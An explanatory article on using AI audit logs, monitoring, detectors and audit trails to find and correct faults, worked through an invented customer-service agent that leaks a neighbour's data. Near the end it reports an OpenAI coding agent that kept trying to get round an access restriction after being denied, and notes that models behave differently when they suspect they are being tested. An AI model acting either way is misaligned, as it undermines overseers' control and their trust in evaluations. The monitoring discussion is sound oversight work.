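# Turning AI Audit Logs into Corrections

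## The difference between recording a fault and correcting it

An AI audit log is a time-stamped record of what an AI system received, did and produced. The log of a shop's chatbot might hold a customer's question, the database search it ran and the answer it sent back. Software writes these records automatically, so an organisation can collect millions of them without anyone reading one. Correcting a fault takes more work, because somebody has to find the record that shows it, confirm that the fault is real, get a decision on what to do, change the system and check that the change worked. An organisation can record faults well and still leave them uncorrected if one of these steps fails.

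### Records, measurements and audits

A log on its own rarely shows who allowed the system to behave as it did. For that, an organisation needs an audit trail: logs linked to versions, approvals and changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows the chatbot's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income. The conversation log shows the bad advice, but to investigate, the bank also needs to know which model version and prompt templates were in use, who approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, according to the paper, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files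 and email threads.

A log can be useful even if it never leads to a correction. Engineers use old logs to reproduce failures when debugging, and a record that nobody has opened for a year can still settle a dispute over what a system told a customer. Ojewale and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended.

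Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, by people or by software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, defines it very broadly as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including plain data collection. The report uses "post-deployment" for the period after a system goes into at least partial operation. Under these definitions, a company that stores data from a deployed system is monitoring it even if no one ever looks at the data.

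The NIST report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
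- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Rao and colleagues concede that functionality, compliance and security problems overlap. A chatbot that reveals one customer's address to another has a functionality problem and very likely a compliance problem. If somebody tricked it into the disclosure, it also has a security problem.

The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop drew 33 specialists from federal agencies, another drew 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The categories are good evidence of what practitioners find missing, but not of how well anyone's monitoring performs, which nobody measured. The literature review stops at June 2025. The NIST report describes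 best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still nascent. There were complaints about cost and weak incentives, and one attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

The literature doesn't agree on how monitoring differs from an audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against pre-existing standards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, deliberately combine the two. They turn NIST's six monitoring categories into six kinds of audit, and they want auditors to use statistics to check continuously whether a deployed system breaks stated constraints. The workable distinction is probably that monitoring produces a stream of measurements, while an audit examines a system or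 an organisation against stated criteria and ends in findings.

An alert is an automatic signal that a record may show a problem. A finding is a problem that somebody has confirmed and described well enough to act on. A corrective action removes the cause of a finding. People easily mistake containment for corrective action, but containment limits the damage and leaves the cause in place.

### When data can change a decision

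Monitoring data is actionable if it would lead a named person with authority to act differently in time to correct the fault. Otherwise, it is no use for correction, however accurate or widely read it is.

In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly deployed new code in its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to the market. The mistake set off an old, defective function that could not recognise when an order was complete. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that an internal system generated 97 automated emails about the error before the markets opened on 1 August. The emails named the router and went to a group of staff, but Knight did not act on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

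The firm had the data before it lost any money. But it had not designed those emails as alerts, and according to the SEC it also lacked adequate written procedures to guide employees through a serious technical incident. The same 97 emails might have prevented the loss if they had gone to one engineer with the power to keep the router offline that morning. Whether data is actionable depends at least as much on the organisation as on the data, so buying a monitoring tool is not enough to make it actionable.

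This is also why it helps to set the trigger for an investigation before anything goes wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) holds that an audit should state what the organisation monitors, how often it checks, and what change should prompt further investigation. Without such a trigger, a dashboard can show accurate figures every day and still leave each reader free to decide that the latest one is probably fine.

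### One disclosure, followed to the end

Suppose a company has an AI customer-service agent that can look up customers' orders. The agent handles 10 million conversations a month and discloses another customer's data in about 100 of them. The company could truthfully state in its monthly report that 99.999% of conversations had no such disclosure.

In one of the hundred, a woman asks where her parcel is. The agent searches for her account by surname and postcode, opens the account of a neighbour with the same surname, and replies with the neighbour's address and latest order. It takes six stages to get from that reply to a system that no longer makes the mistake.

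The first is capture. The log has to show both who was asking and which account the agent opened. If the company keeps only the text of the conversation, this reply looks like any correct one, because both are polite sentences containing an address, and the missing information can't be recovered later.

Detection means picking this record out from the other 10 million. Software could raise an alert when the customer who logged in doesn't own the account that the agent opened. Or the woman might complain, though she has little reason to if her own parcel arrives.

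An alert still needs confirmation. A reviewer opens the record and considers innocent explanations. Two people with the same surname may live together and share an account, in which case the agent did nothing wrong. Here they don't, so the reviewer writes down what the agent disclosed, to whom, and under what circumstances, and the company now has a finding.

Then somebody has to decide whether the company should switch off account lookup for everyone, which would mean long queues for human staff, or leave it running while engineers work on the fault, which would mean more disclosures. The reviewer who confirmed the problem usually has no power to make that decision. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger dangers, also makes the point that detection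 may leave a hazard unchanged if nobody has usable authority to intervene.

Correction follows if the decision calls for it. Switching off the lookup or adding a filter that masks addresses in replies is containment. The company owes the neighbour an apology in any case, but an apology changes nothing in the system. The corrective action is to alter the search so that it can return only the account of the customer who has logged in. That is a small software change. A fault in the model itself is harder to correct because, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, the short deadlines for correcting a live system rule out full retraining.

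The last stage is verification. Engineers put the woman's question to the changed system, and the company watches for more mismatched accounts over the following weeks. Until these checks are done, it knows that somebody changed the search but not whether the disclosures have stopped. It should also log the correction. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists guiding questions for conformity with the AI Act, including whether the logs capture a corrective action after a serious incident.

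Existing accounts most easily leave out the verification stage. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and also arrived at six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. They suggest verification only in their recommendations for future work, where they propose measuring whether the original problem went away, whether it came back, and whether the response caused trouble elsewhere in the system.

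### Why one weak stage is enough

Suppose that 100 separate faults enter this chain, and that each stage passes 80% of the true problems that reach it. That sounds like a respectable organisation. Capture leaves 80 faults, detection 64, confirmation 51, decision 41, correction 33 and verification 26. As a formula:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If each stage passes 90% of faults, the share that gets through all six is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the company still loses about half of them along the way. To get 90 of the 100 through, each stage would have to pass about 98.3%.

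These rates are hypothetical. Multiplying them is valid even if the stages influence one another, because each rate applies only to the problems that reached that stage. The last rate counts confirmed fixes, though a fix can hold without anyone checking it. At 80% per stage, the company attempts to correct 33 faults and can confirm that 26 were fixed.

The share of faults that make it through every stage is the product of the stages' pass rates, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. Suppose five stages pass 95% each, but only 20% of findings get a decision because the company has never settled who may switch off the lookup. Then about 15 faults in 100 make it through. Replacing the 95% detector with a perfect one would raise that to about 16, while getting decisions on half of the findings would raise it to 39. Better detection is easier to buy, but in this case it would be close to a waste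 of money.

A fair objection is that faults repeat. The account search causes many disclosures, and the company needs to catch only one of them to learn about the fault. If each of 100 disclosures in a month had an independent 5% chance of leading to a finding, the chance of at least one finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Repetition therefore helps in the early stages, although disclosures with the same cause tend to look alike, and a check that misses one may well miss them all. It helps much less from the decision onwards, because even a hundred findings about the same search still need a decision from the same manager.

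Organisations also seem to have the least help with the later stages. Naveed and colleagues found that support decreases as monitoring moves from detection towards diagnosis and response. Detection and alerting are mostly automated, while people still do much of the investigating by hand. The most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 of their 94 sources, was working out which component had caused a fault. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30. The responses they found were mainly automatic retraining and filters that block forbidden output. Both usually carry out a preset action whatever the cause.

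Those figures count what authors chose to write about, and many of the sources were websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or a method, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine had tested theirs in live production. The review is decent evidence that tools for the later stages are scarce, but it doesn't show how many real faults are lost at those stages.

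## Deciding what to record

A company has to choose what to log before it knows which fault it will be looking for. It is safer to list the decisions that the records may have to support, and then work out which fields those decisions require, than to keep whatever the software logs by default. For the invented customer-service agent, someone may have to decide whether a reply disclosed anything, which component to switch off or change, and which customers to tell.

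### Fields and the questions they answer

| Field | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Did the customer ask for this, or did the agent volunteer it? |
| Output | What did the customer actually see? |
| Tool calls, with their results | Did the wrong address come from the database, or did the model invent it? |
| Versions of model, prompt, tools and policy | What changed just before the fault began? |
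| User or account | Was this customer entitled to the information? |
| Human approval | Did a person allow this, and who? |
| Eventual outcome | Did the reply do any harm? |

"Policy" here means the rules on what the agent may do, such as how large a refund it can grant without asking anyone.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests a similar list for tracing the cause of a risky event: a snapshot of the input, the model version, the steps the system took, the time, and the user or service that made the request. For significant changes to the system, the paper suggests recording the old and new versions, the time of the switch, the reason, and the person who initiated it. Researchers wrote these questions with a bank's developers and compliance staff, and left empirical evaluation to future work.

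A version label helps only if the model it refers to stays the same. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the log will show no change on the day the behaviour changed. A company that trains its own model also needs to record the data it used. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends using experiment tracking to trace a model to its training data and giving each dataset a unique identifier.

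The outcome is probably the hardest field to capture, because it usually happens later and somewhere else. For example, a neighbour whose address leaked might phone to complain three weeks later. Unless the complaints system and the conversation log share an identifier, nobody will connect the complaint to the conversation.

A log that records only who approved an action doesn't show what that person looked at before approving it. If one supervisor approves 400 refunds in an hour, the timing is more informative than the approvals, because it leaves an average of nine seconds for each refund. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight.

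### A fault that only the tool version can locate

Suppose that the agent's lookup tool originally finds accounts by the customer number of whoever has logged in. Version 4.2 adds a search by surname and postcode, so that the agent can also find orders that people placed as guests. On 3 June, engineers move a randomly chosen half of the conversations to version 4.2. On the same day, the company switches every conversation from model M7 to model M8. Six days later, all conversations use version 4.2. The company confirms the first disclosure in the middle of August and goes back to its June records, which look like this:

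| Time | Logged-in customer | Account opened | Model | Prompt | Lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 16:40 | 51102 | 51102 | M7 | P31 | 4.1 |
| 3 June, 09:14 | 20417 | 20417 | M8 | P31 | 4.1 |
| 3 June, 09:15 | 88630 | 88652 | M8 | P31 | 4.2 |

Only the third record is a disclosure. Counting all such records on either side of the change gives:

| Period | Model | Lookup tool | Conversations | Disclosures |
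|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 2 June | M7 | 4.1 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| 3 to 8 June | M8 | 4.1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 3 to 8 June | M8 | 4.2 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Without the lookup tool column, the log would show 2 million conversations on M7 with no disclosures and 2 million on M8 with ten. Anyone reading it would blame the new model. The company would go back to M7, at some cost, and the disclosures would continue at about 100 a month.

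With the column in place, the log shows that the model is probably not the cause, because M8 did no harm in a million conversations with the old tool. If the tool made no difference, each of the ten disclosures would have been equally likely to fall in either half, and the chance of all ten involving version 4.2 would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This is strong evidence that the tool mattered, but it depends on the random split. If engineers had moved one region first, something else about that region could explain the difference. Ojewale and colleagues note more generally that a trail gives the order of events but not their causes.

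### Turning versions and approvals into events

The table also doesn't show who allowed version 4.2 to go live, or on what evidence. Ojewale and colleagues' design is meant to keep such facts in the same place as the technical ones. It has three layers, called capture, store and use.

Small pieces of software called emitters record events from inside tools the company already runs. One emitter writes an event when a training run ends, another when a new version goes live or its settings change, and another when the system answers a request. People also write events when they approve something, permit a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or scope (a risk waiver), or sign off a statement, such as that an evaluation is complete (an attestation). Each of these human-written events includes the person who decided, the reason, and the versions the decision applies to.

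The store layer puts all events into one sequence that allows additions but no edits. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. In the use layer, an auditor checks that nobody has altered the sequence, filters it by identifier to rebuild a timeline, and exports the relevant part. The system can also log the export as an event, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

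Incidents and repairs go into the same sequence. The trail should hold the time of detection, the person who assessed the problem, the evidence, the decision and any follow-up duties. A repaired version needs a documented reason, a new evaluation and an approval that links it to its predecessor. For the invented company, the trail might run:

1. 2 June: the product manager approves lookup tool 4.2, with a link to the test results.
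2. 3 June: half of the conversations move to 4.2.
3. 9 June: the rest follow.
4. 14 August: a reviewer opens an incident and attaches the conversation.
5. 14 August: the head of operations suspends the surname search and orders letters to the affected customers.
6. 20 August: engineers deploy version 4.3, with links to the incident, new test results and a new approval.
7. 24 September: the reviewer closes the incident.

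An auditor who reads this can ask why the June tests missed the fault.

The core fields include a model identifier but no tool identifier, so the tool version would go into a free-form "details" field unless the company required a separate field for it. The design allows this through profiles that require extra fields in a given sector. There is also a risk that the team running the customer database changes the lookup tool through its own release process, where nobody has installed an emitter.

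The evidence that the design works is thin. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library that covers part of it, and they describe how a trail would help in two hypothetical cases, the mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. They say the library adds only modest overhead but report no measurements of it, and no auditor or engineer tried it in a study. Incident recording, the part most relevant to corrections, is the least developed, because the command-line tool records approvals, waivers and attestations but a developer would have to write incident events by hand. They leave the question of whether having a trail changes anyone's behaviour to future research.

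### Making alterations visible

A record of who approved what is most valuable when someone would prefer it to be different. The library protects its records with hash chaining. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. The library uses a standard function called SHA-256 and computes the hash of each new record from the record's contents together with the hash of the record before it:

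hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose the product manager later edits record 1 so that somebody else appears to have approved version 4.2. The record's contents no longer match the hash stored with it. If the manager recalculates that hash, record 2's hash no longer matches, because it was computed using the old one. A verification program that recomputes the chain's hashes from the start finds the first mismatch.

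The hash chain doesn't prevent changes to the log, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash in it. A plain chain also doesn't reveal when the newest records have been removed, because the remaining hashes still match. Detecting either change requires something outside the file, such as a copy of the latest hash held by an independent timestamping service. Ojewale and colleagues suggest timestamping of this kind, along with cryptographic signatures, as a stronger option. Even with these additions, the chain can't reveal events that nobody logged or records that were false when written.

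### How much to keep, and for how long

Random sampling saves money but works badly for rare faults. If the invented company logs a random 1% of its conversations, it keeps 100,000 records a month, which on average include one of the 100 disclosures. In about 37% of months (0.99¹⁰⁰), they include none. Over the six days in June, the sample would most likely have contained no disclosures, so the company couldn't have compared the tool versions. It also couldn't have identified all the other customers it had exposed.

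A reasonable compromise is to log short fields for every conversation and full text for a random sample. Account numbers and versions might take 500 bytes per conversation, or 5 gigabytes a month, which is cheap to store. The company could also keep the full text whenever a rule fires, for instance when the account opened isn't the customer's own. The rules catch faults the company has anticipated, and the random sample may catch some of the others. Storing only monthly totals would be cheaper, but nobody could trace a total back to the individual conversations.

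How long to keep records depends on how long faults take to surface. In both of the hypothetical cases in Ojewale and colleagues, the problem surfaces months after launch. If the invented company had deleted its logs after 30 days, every record left by mid-August would show M8 and version 4.2, and there would be nothing to compare the tool column with.

Longer retention increases the risk to privacy. The log of a disclosure contains a second copy of the neighbour's address, and a large store of conversations can itself leak. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning, from work on AI agents, that timestamps and details of activity could let a third party identify users. They also quote a description of the general problem as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which a more detailed record is more useful to an investigator but also exposes more.

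The company can ease this trade-off by keeping some records longer than others. Approvals and version changes take little space and contain little about customers, so it can keep them for as long as the system runs. It can delete conversation text much sooner. Hash chaining makes deletion awkward, because removing a record breaks the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging only hashes and redacted summaries for each event, with pointers to fuller logs under tighter access control. The company could then delete the fuller text without breaking the chain. But hashing does little to protect something short, such as a postcode, because anyone can hash every postcode and look for the match.

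Access to the logs needs limits for the same reason. A reviewer confirming a disclosure has to see the address, but an engineer counting disclosures by tool version doesn't. The logs also record what employees do, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to justify surveilling workers.

### Records that somebody else holds, or nobody does

Many companies rent their model from a provider, so the evidence is split between the two. The provider knows exactly which model version answered, while the company knows which customer had logged in and which account the tool opened, so neither can reconstruct the disclosure alone. The recruitment toolkit therefore includes questions about whether logs capture each call to an external model, what it returned and its version. It also covers how the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) divide responsibility for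 collecting and analysing the logs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* added only one requirement in response to 128 practitioners' reviews of its draft, and it concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies.

Companies can rarely share their full logs. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Ojewale and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which each party publishes a signed reference to its own record, plus a few harmless fields such as the model version. An auditor can then check that two records belong together without reading either in full. A provider has little reason to do this unasked, so the customer probably has to require it in the contract.

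Every log misses some activity. Suppose 2 million of the invented company's 10 million monthly conversations come through a phone line that a contractor connected directly to the lookup tool, bypassing the logging software. If faults are equally common there, 20 of the 100 disclosures leave no record. The log shows 80 disclosures in 8 million conversations, the same rate as before, so nothing in it looks wrong. The company would write to 80 neighbours and believe it had reached everyone.

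Gaps like this can arise whenever a system is built piece by piece. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to collect logs from infrastructure whose parts run separately, and to know what employees do with AI services on personal accounts or devices. A company can find some of these gaps by comparing its log with a count from elsewhere, though it has no such count for personal accounts. For example, if the customer database served 6 million lookups in a month and the agent's log contains 4.8 million, something made 1.2 million lookups that the log didn't record.

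### What EU law requires, and what the standard may add

The automatic logging that the EU's AI Act requires applies only to high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software and probably excludes a shop's customer-service agent. It must be possible throughout the system's lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a page that reproduces the law's text, the records must help with three tasks:

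- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

The law leaves the choice of fields mostly open. It sets a minimum list only for certain biometric identification systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention tool versions, but a high-risk system that didn't log them would arguably fall short of the requirements, because a change of tool can be a substantial modification.

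*Article 19*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period in both cases. Because the duty covers only logs under their control, neither a provider nor a deployer has to keep records that only the other holds. These duties start to apply in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

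A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is supposed to make the expectations more concrete. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The vote on the ISO/IEC draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026, but its status since then is unclear. The German standards body DIN cites an "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" and a final European draft on its *Artificial intelligence* project page, while StandICT.eu still lists the international text as a final draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, links the European version to the AI Act and gives its publication date as June 2027. Companies designing their logs now therefore have to decide for themselves how much traceability is appropriate.

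### Revising the choice

Any list of fields will be incomplete. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks how insights from log analysis feed back into the monitoring plan, and how logged risks reach the people who develop the system. It also asks whether the logs show that a planned check took place, and which version of the plan was in force at the time. The toolkit includes these questions for a company to answer but doesn't prescribe a method.

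If the invented company had begun without a tool column, it should end the August investigation by adding one, along with a daily check for accounts that don't belong to the logged-in customer. It would then face the toolkit's question about how to keep old logs consistent with a new format. It should mark older records "not recorded" in the new column, because someone could later read a blank as "no tool used".

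## Finding real problems among millions of records

At ten minutes each, one month of the invented company's conversations would take about 1.7 million hours to read, which is a month's work for more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. The company therefore has to select conversations for review automatically, and every selection method misses some faults.

### What each search method misses

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the account that the agent opened doesn't belong to the customer who logged in. The rule needs only the short fields in the log, and anyone can see why it fired. But it catches only the problems its author anticipated. Suppose the surname search returns a list of matching customers with their addresses, and the agent sometimes reads out an address without opening that account. The rule would miss this. It would also flag plenty of harmless conversations,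 because couples share accounts and people look up orders for their elderly parents.

A trained classifier learns from past conversations that people have labelled as disclosures or as harmless, then gives each new conversation a score. The company chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more disclosures but also flags more harmless conversations. A classifier can recognise wordings that no rule lists. It is weakest on faults unlike its examples, and a company that has confirmed only a few dozen disclosures has little to train it on.

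An activation probe is a classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as it works instead of the text it produces. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter covering papers from January 2026, reports that probes can protect against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) with orders of magnitude less compute than classifiers built on language models. A company that rents its model usually can't use probes, because it has no access to the model's internals.

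A language model can read the whole transcript, including tool calls, and judge it in context. For example, it might detect that the customer asked about her mother's parcel and supplied her mother's order number. But if the log doesn't show whose address the agent gave out, the language model has to guess. It may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking, especially if the two are the same model. Running it on every conversation is also expensive. At 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation and a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, reading everything would cost $20,000 a month, while reading 10,000 conversations that a cheaper method had already flagged would cost $20.

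All of these methods require somebody to know roughly what the fault looks like, so reviewers need clustering to look for faults that nobody has imagined yet. Software converts each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar conversations get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that lie close together. A reviewer reads a few conversations from each group and looks for groups that are new or growing. This could reveal, for example, that 3,000 customers asked last week about a discount that the agent had made up. It would probably miss the disclosures, because a reply with a neighbour's address reads just like a reply with the right one, and all 100 would end up in a very large group about parcels. Embeddings can also support a more targeted search. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and fast, with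 reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating.

Customers know things no log contains, such as where they live, and they report faults no one was looking for. But they report only what they notice and care about, so a month without complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Random sampling is likely to miss rare faults, whether it is used to choose which conversations to record or which to read. But it is useful for estimating how common a fault is, because it gives every conversation the same chance of being read.

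### Why almost every alert is false

Suppose the company's best detector has a recall of 90%, meaning that it raises an alert for 90% of the disclosures. It also raises an alert for 0.1% of the harmless conversations. Both figures sound impressive, but they produce this month:

| | Disclosures | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | about 10,000 |
| No alert | 10 | about 9,990,000 |

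Precision, the share of alerts that are real problems, is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 1,680 hours, a month's work for ten or eleven people.

The detector isn't bad. The trouble is that harmless conversations outnumber disclosures by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones swamps the real finds. If *p* is the share of conversations that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

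precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A vendor who tested this detector on equal numbers of bad and harmless conversations could truthfully advertise 99.9% precision. At the invented company, half of the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 111,000. Buyers should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate and calculate the precision for their own traffic.

Adding a second check is usually easier than building a detector that good. Suppose a language model rereads the 10,090 flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alerts and 200 false ones, which raises precision to 30%. One person can review them in about 48 hours, or little more than a week of work. However, the second check also discards some true alerts, so the number of missed disclosures rises from 10 to 14 or 15.

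The 2% figure must be measured on the first detector's false alerts. These are the harmless conversations that look most like disclosures, and a second check that does well on ordinary traffic may do much worse on them. If it kept 20% of them, about 2,000 false alerts would remain, precision would be about 4%, and the review would take nearly 350 hours. The second check is more likely to do well if it has information the first one lacked, such as a list of customers who have agreed to share an account.

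### Alert fatigue

People probably don't read the ten-thousandth alert as carefully as the first, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. People who receive too many alerts tend to become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue.

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. It also cites earlier studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no clinical response. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a literature review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms.

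*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after the introduction of a manual on handling them. Before the manual, nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms, meaning they silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it, or switched it off without looking for the cause. Afterwards, the figure was 53.06%, so the manual seems to have helped, but most alarms still didn't get a proper response.

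Some evidence also suggests that useless alarms in particular wear people out. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.60 among nurses for whom fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable, and 35.36 among those for whom more than 70% were. The gap is large, at about one standard deviation. But the nurses reported their own fatigue, and a cross-sectional survey can't rule out that exhausted nurses simply judge more alarms to be useless.

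An alarm can be accurate and still useless. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false, but it also describes alarms for conditions that usually correct themselves within seconds, such as low oxygen or a change in heart rate. Similarly, the invented company's rule can fire for a couple who share an account. The accounts do differ, but there is nothing to fix, so the company should count these alerts as false when it calculates precision.

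Even if 80% of hospital alarms need no response, nurses still get one that does in every five. With its first detector alone, the invented company gets one real disclosure per 112 alerts, so a reviewer works for nearly 19 hours to find each one. If reviewers responded effectively to only 38.9% of alerts, as the nurses did before the manual, they would confirm 35 of the 90 disclosures. If the second check shortened the list enough for them to respond effectively to 80% of it, they would confirm 68 of the 86 disclosures left. The comparison is loose, because nurses hear alarms while treating patients and reviewers have no other work. But a filter that discards some real alerts can still increase the number of problems that people find.

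### Estimating what the search missed

People review only the conversations that raise an alert, so a company can count its false alerts but won't know which problems it missed unless it also checks the other conversations.

A random sample of unflagged conversations is unlikely to reveal a rare problem unless the sample is very large. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations, which takes 500 hours, and find nothing wrong. If 0.1% of unflagged conversations were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 conversations, and only 100 disclosures actually occur. If the detector missed all 100, a sample of 3,000 would still include none of them 97% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 100 conversations are bad, reviewers would have to read about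 300,000 and find nothing.

Sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. For instance, reviewers could read 3,000 of the 20,000 conversations that scored just below the alert threshold. If those 20,000 contained ten missed disclosures, the reviewers would find one or two on average. This sample would not catch misses with low scores, so the company still needs to read some conversations chosen at random from the full set.

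The company can also plant known failures. It adds 200 made-up disclosures to the log, runs the search as usual, and counts how many come out at the other end. If the search catches 171, the estimated recall is 171/200, or 85.5%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.855 × 0.145 / 200) ≈ 0.049

So recall on cases like these is 85.5%, give or take 5 percentage points. Dividing the number of confirmed real disclosures by the recall then gives an estimate of the total: 86 / 0.855 is about 100. (Someone has to remove the planted cases before anyone counts the real ones or writes to customers.)

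The search's 85.5% catch rate on planted disclosures may not hold for real ones. People who write planted cases tend to write the failures they can imagine, and often the same people built the detector around those failures. Planted cases may also be more blatant than real ones, or have telltale features such as invented names. If the search catches only half of real disclosures, the 86 confirmed disclosures imply a total of 172, so the company has missed another 86. Having someone outside the detection team create the planted cases by adapting real past disclosures should reduce the problem.

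Testers who try to provoke the AI system into failing, instead of writing the failure themselves, face a different problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that models are getting better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look designed to test them. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. A provoked failure can therefore differ from a natural one in ways that are hard to predict.

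Customer complaints provide a rough check on the search's recall. Suppose ten customers independently report disclosures in a month, and the search has already flagged eight of those disclosures. That suggests a recall of about 80%, with a very wide margin of error. The estimate is probably too high, because the disclosures that customers notice are likely to be the ones that software finds easily too.

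### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI faces a similar search problem with the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session ends, the monitor reads it, including the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes, and people review the suspicious cases.

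In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked many of those alerts. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

About 200 moderate alerts a month is few enough for people to read carefully. But a low count could mean that serious misbehaviour is rare or that the monitor misses most of it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported through other channels, which is stronger evidence if there were many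 reports. If there were 30, a monitor that misses one such case in ten would still have about a 4% chance of flagging them all.

The monitor led to at least one correction. An agent that had been denied access kept trying to get round the restriction, and OpenAI found that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged this. It revised the prompt, and similar incidents became less frequent, though they didn't stop.

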